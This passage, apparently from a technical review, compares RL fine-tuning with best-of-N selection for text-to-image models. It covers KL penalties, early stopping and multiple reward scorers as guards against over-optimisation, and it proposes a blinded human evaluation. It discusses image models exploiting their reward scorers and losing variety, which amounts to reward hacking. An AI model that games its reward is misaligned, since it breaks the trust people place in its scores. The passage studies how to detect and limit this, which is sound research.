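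The effect of a KL penalty also depends on which model it uses for comparison. Hu and colleagues found that DPOK, which has a KL penalty, ended with less variety than DDPO, which has none (1.279 compared with 1.289). But in the form they give for DPOK, the penalty compares the model with its previous version. That limits each update, but the model can still drift far from the original over many updates.

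Early stopping has worked less well. In the DAV experiment, the DDPO and DRaFT results come from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation, when both models had already lost more than a quarter of their original variety. Stopping earlier would have preserved more variety but reached a lower reward. The developer also needs some measure other than the training reward to know when to stop.

Liu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty does more than early stopping, because their penalised runs took longer to reach the same reward but produced better images. The final scores alone are not enough to show this, since the unpenalised run might have reached 0.95 on GenEval before most of the loss in image quality, but they also base the claim on learning curves. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty acted much like early stopping, because the gold score depended on how far the model had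 moved, not on whether it was penalised. Both findings can be true, because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal KL, while Liu and colleagues compared them at equal training reward.

Using several rewards helps if the scorers make different mistakes, because an image that exploits one scorer then gains less from the average. But the mix protects only qualities that at least one scorer measures. For example, Han and colleagues used a mix of three scores, and Flow-DPO's GenEval score still fell. Each scorer added to the reward also can't be used as an independent measure in the final test.

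Selection can also use all three safeguards. A developer can penalise movement away from the original model during fine-tuning, stop after fewer rounds or rank images by several scores. A fair comparison would use the same safeguards for both reinforcement learning and selection.

### A fairer comparison

Such a test would involve training models with each method at several strengths, for example by varying the KL penalty for RL and the number of candidates or rounds for selection, and then comparing models that had changed by the same amount.

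Comparing methods at equal KL divergence from the original model is the obvious standard, but it is hard to apply to images. A simple formula gives the KL for best-of-N, but for a model tuned by RL, researchers usually have only an upper bound. Treating that bound as the actual KL would overstate how far RL had moved the model. Comparing methods at equal variety among images for the same prompt is more practical, provided that the measure of variety also responds to style.

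The two approaches should be compared using a reward model that neither used in training. Researchers could build one from human choices between images, following the DNA experiment in the DAV paper. Lee and colleagues split their data into two separate parts and trained a reward model on each, then used one model for training and the other for evaluation. Two reward models of the same design may still make the same mistakes, so human raters would make the final judgment.

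The raters should see sets of images, because a single image can't show a loss of variety. The sets should come from new prompts and appear in random order, without revealing which method made them. Separate questions about match to the prompt, quality and variety would show what each method improves or makes worse. With 500 independent answers, a preference of 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so detecting a true preference of 53% would take more than 1,000 answers.

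Human raters can rank methods differently from reward scores. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on 1.5 million prompts, ReFL had the highest training reward but came fourth with raters. The policy gradient came first with raters, which favours RL, but this result comes from one setting per method, and the experiment did not match the methods for KL or variety.
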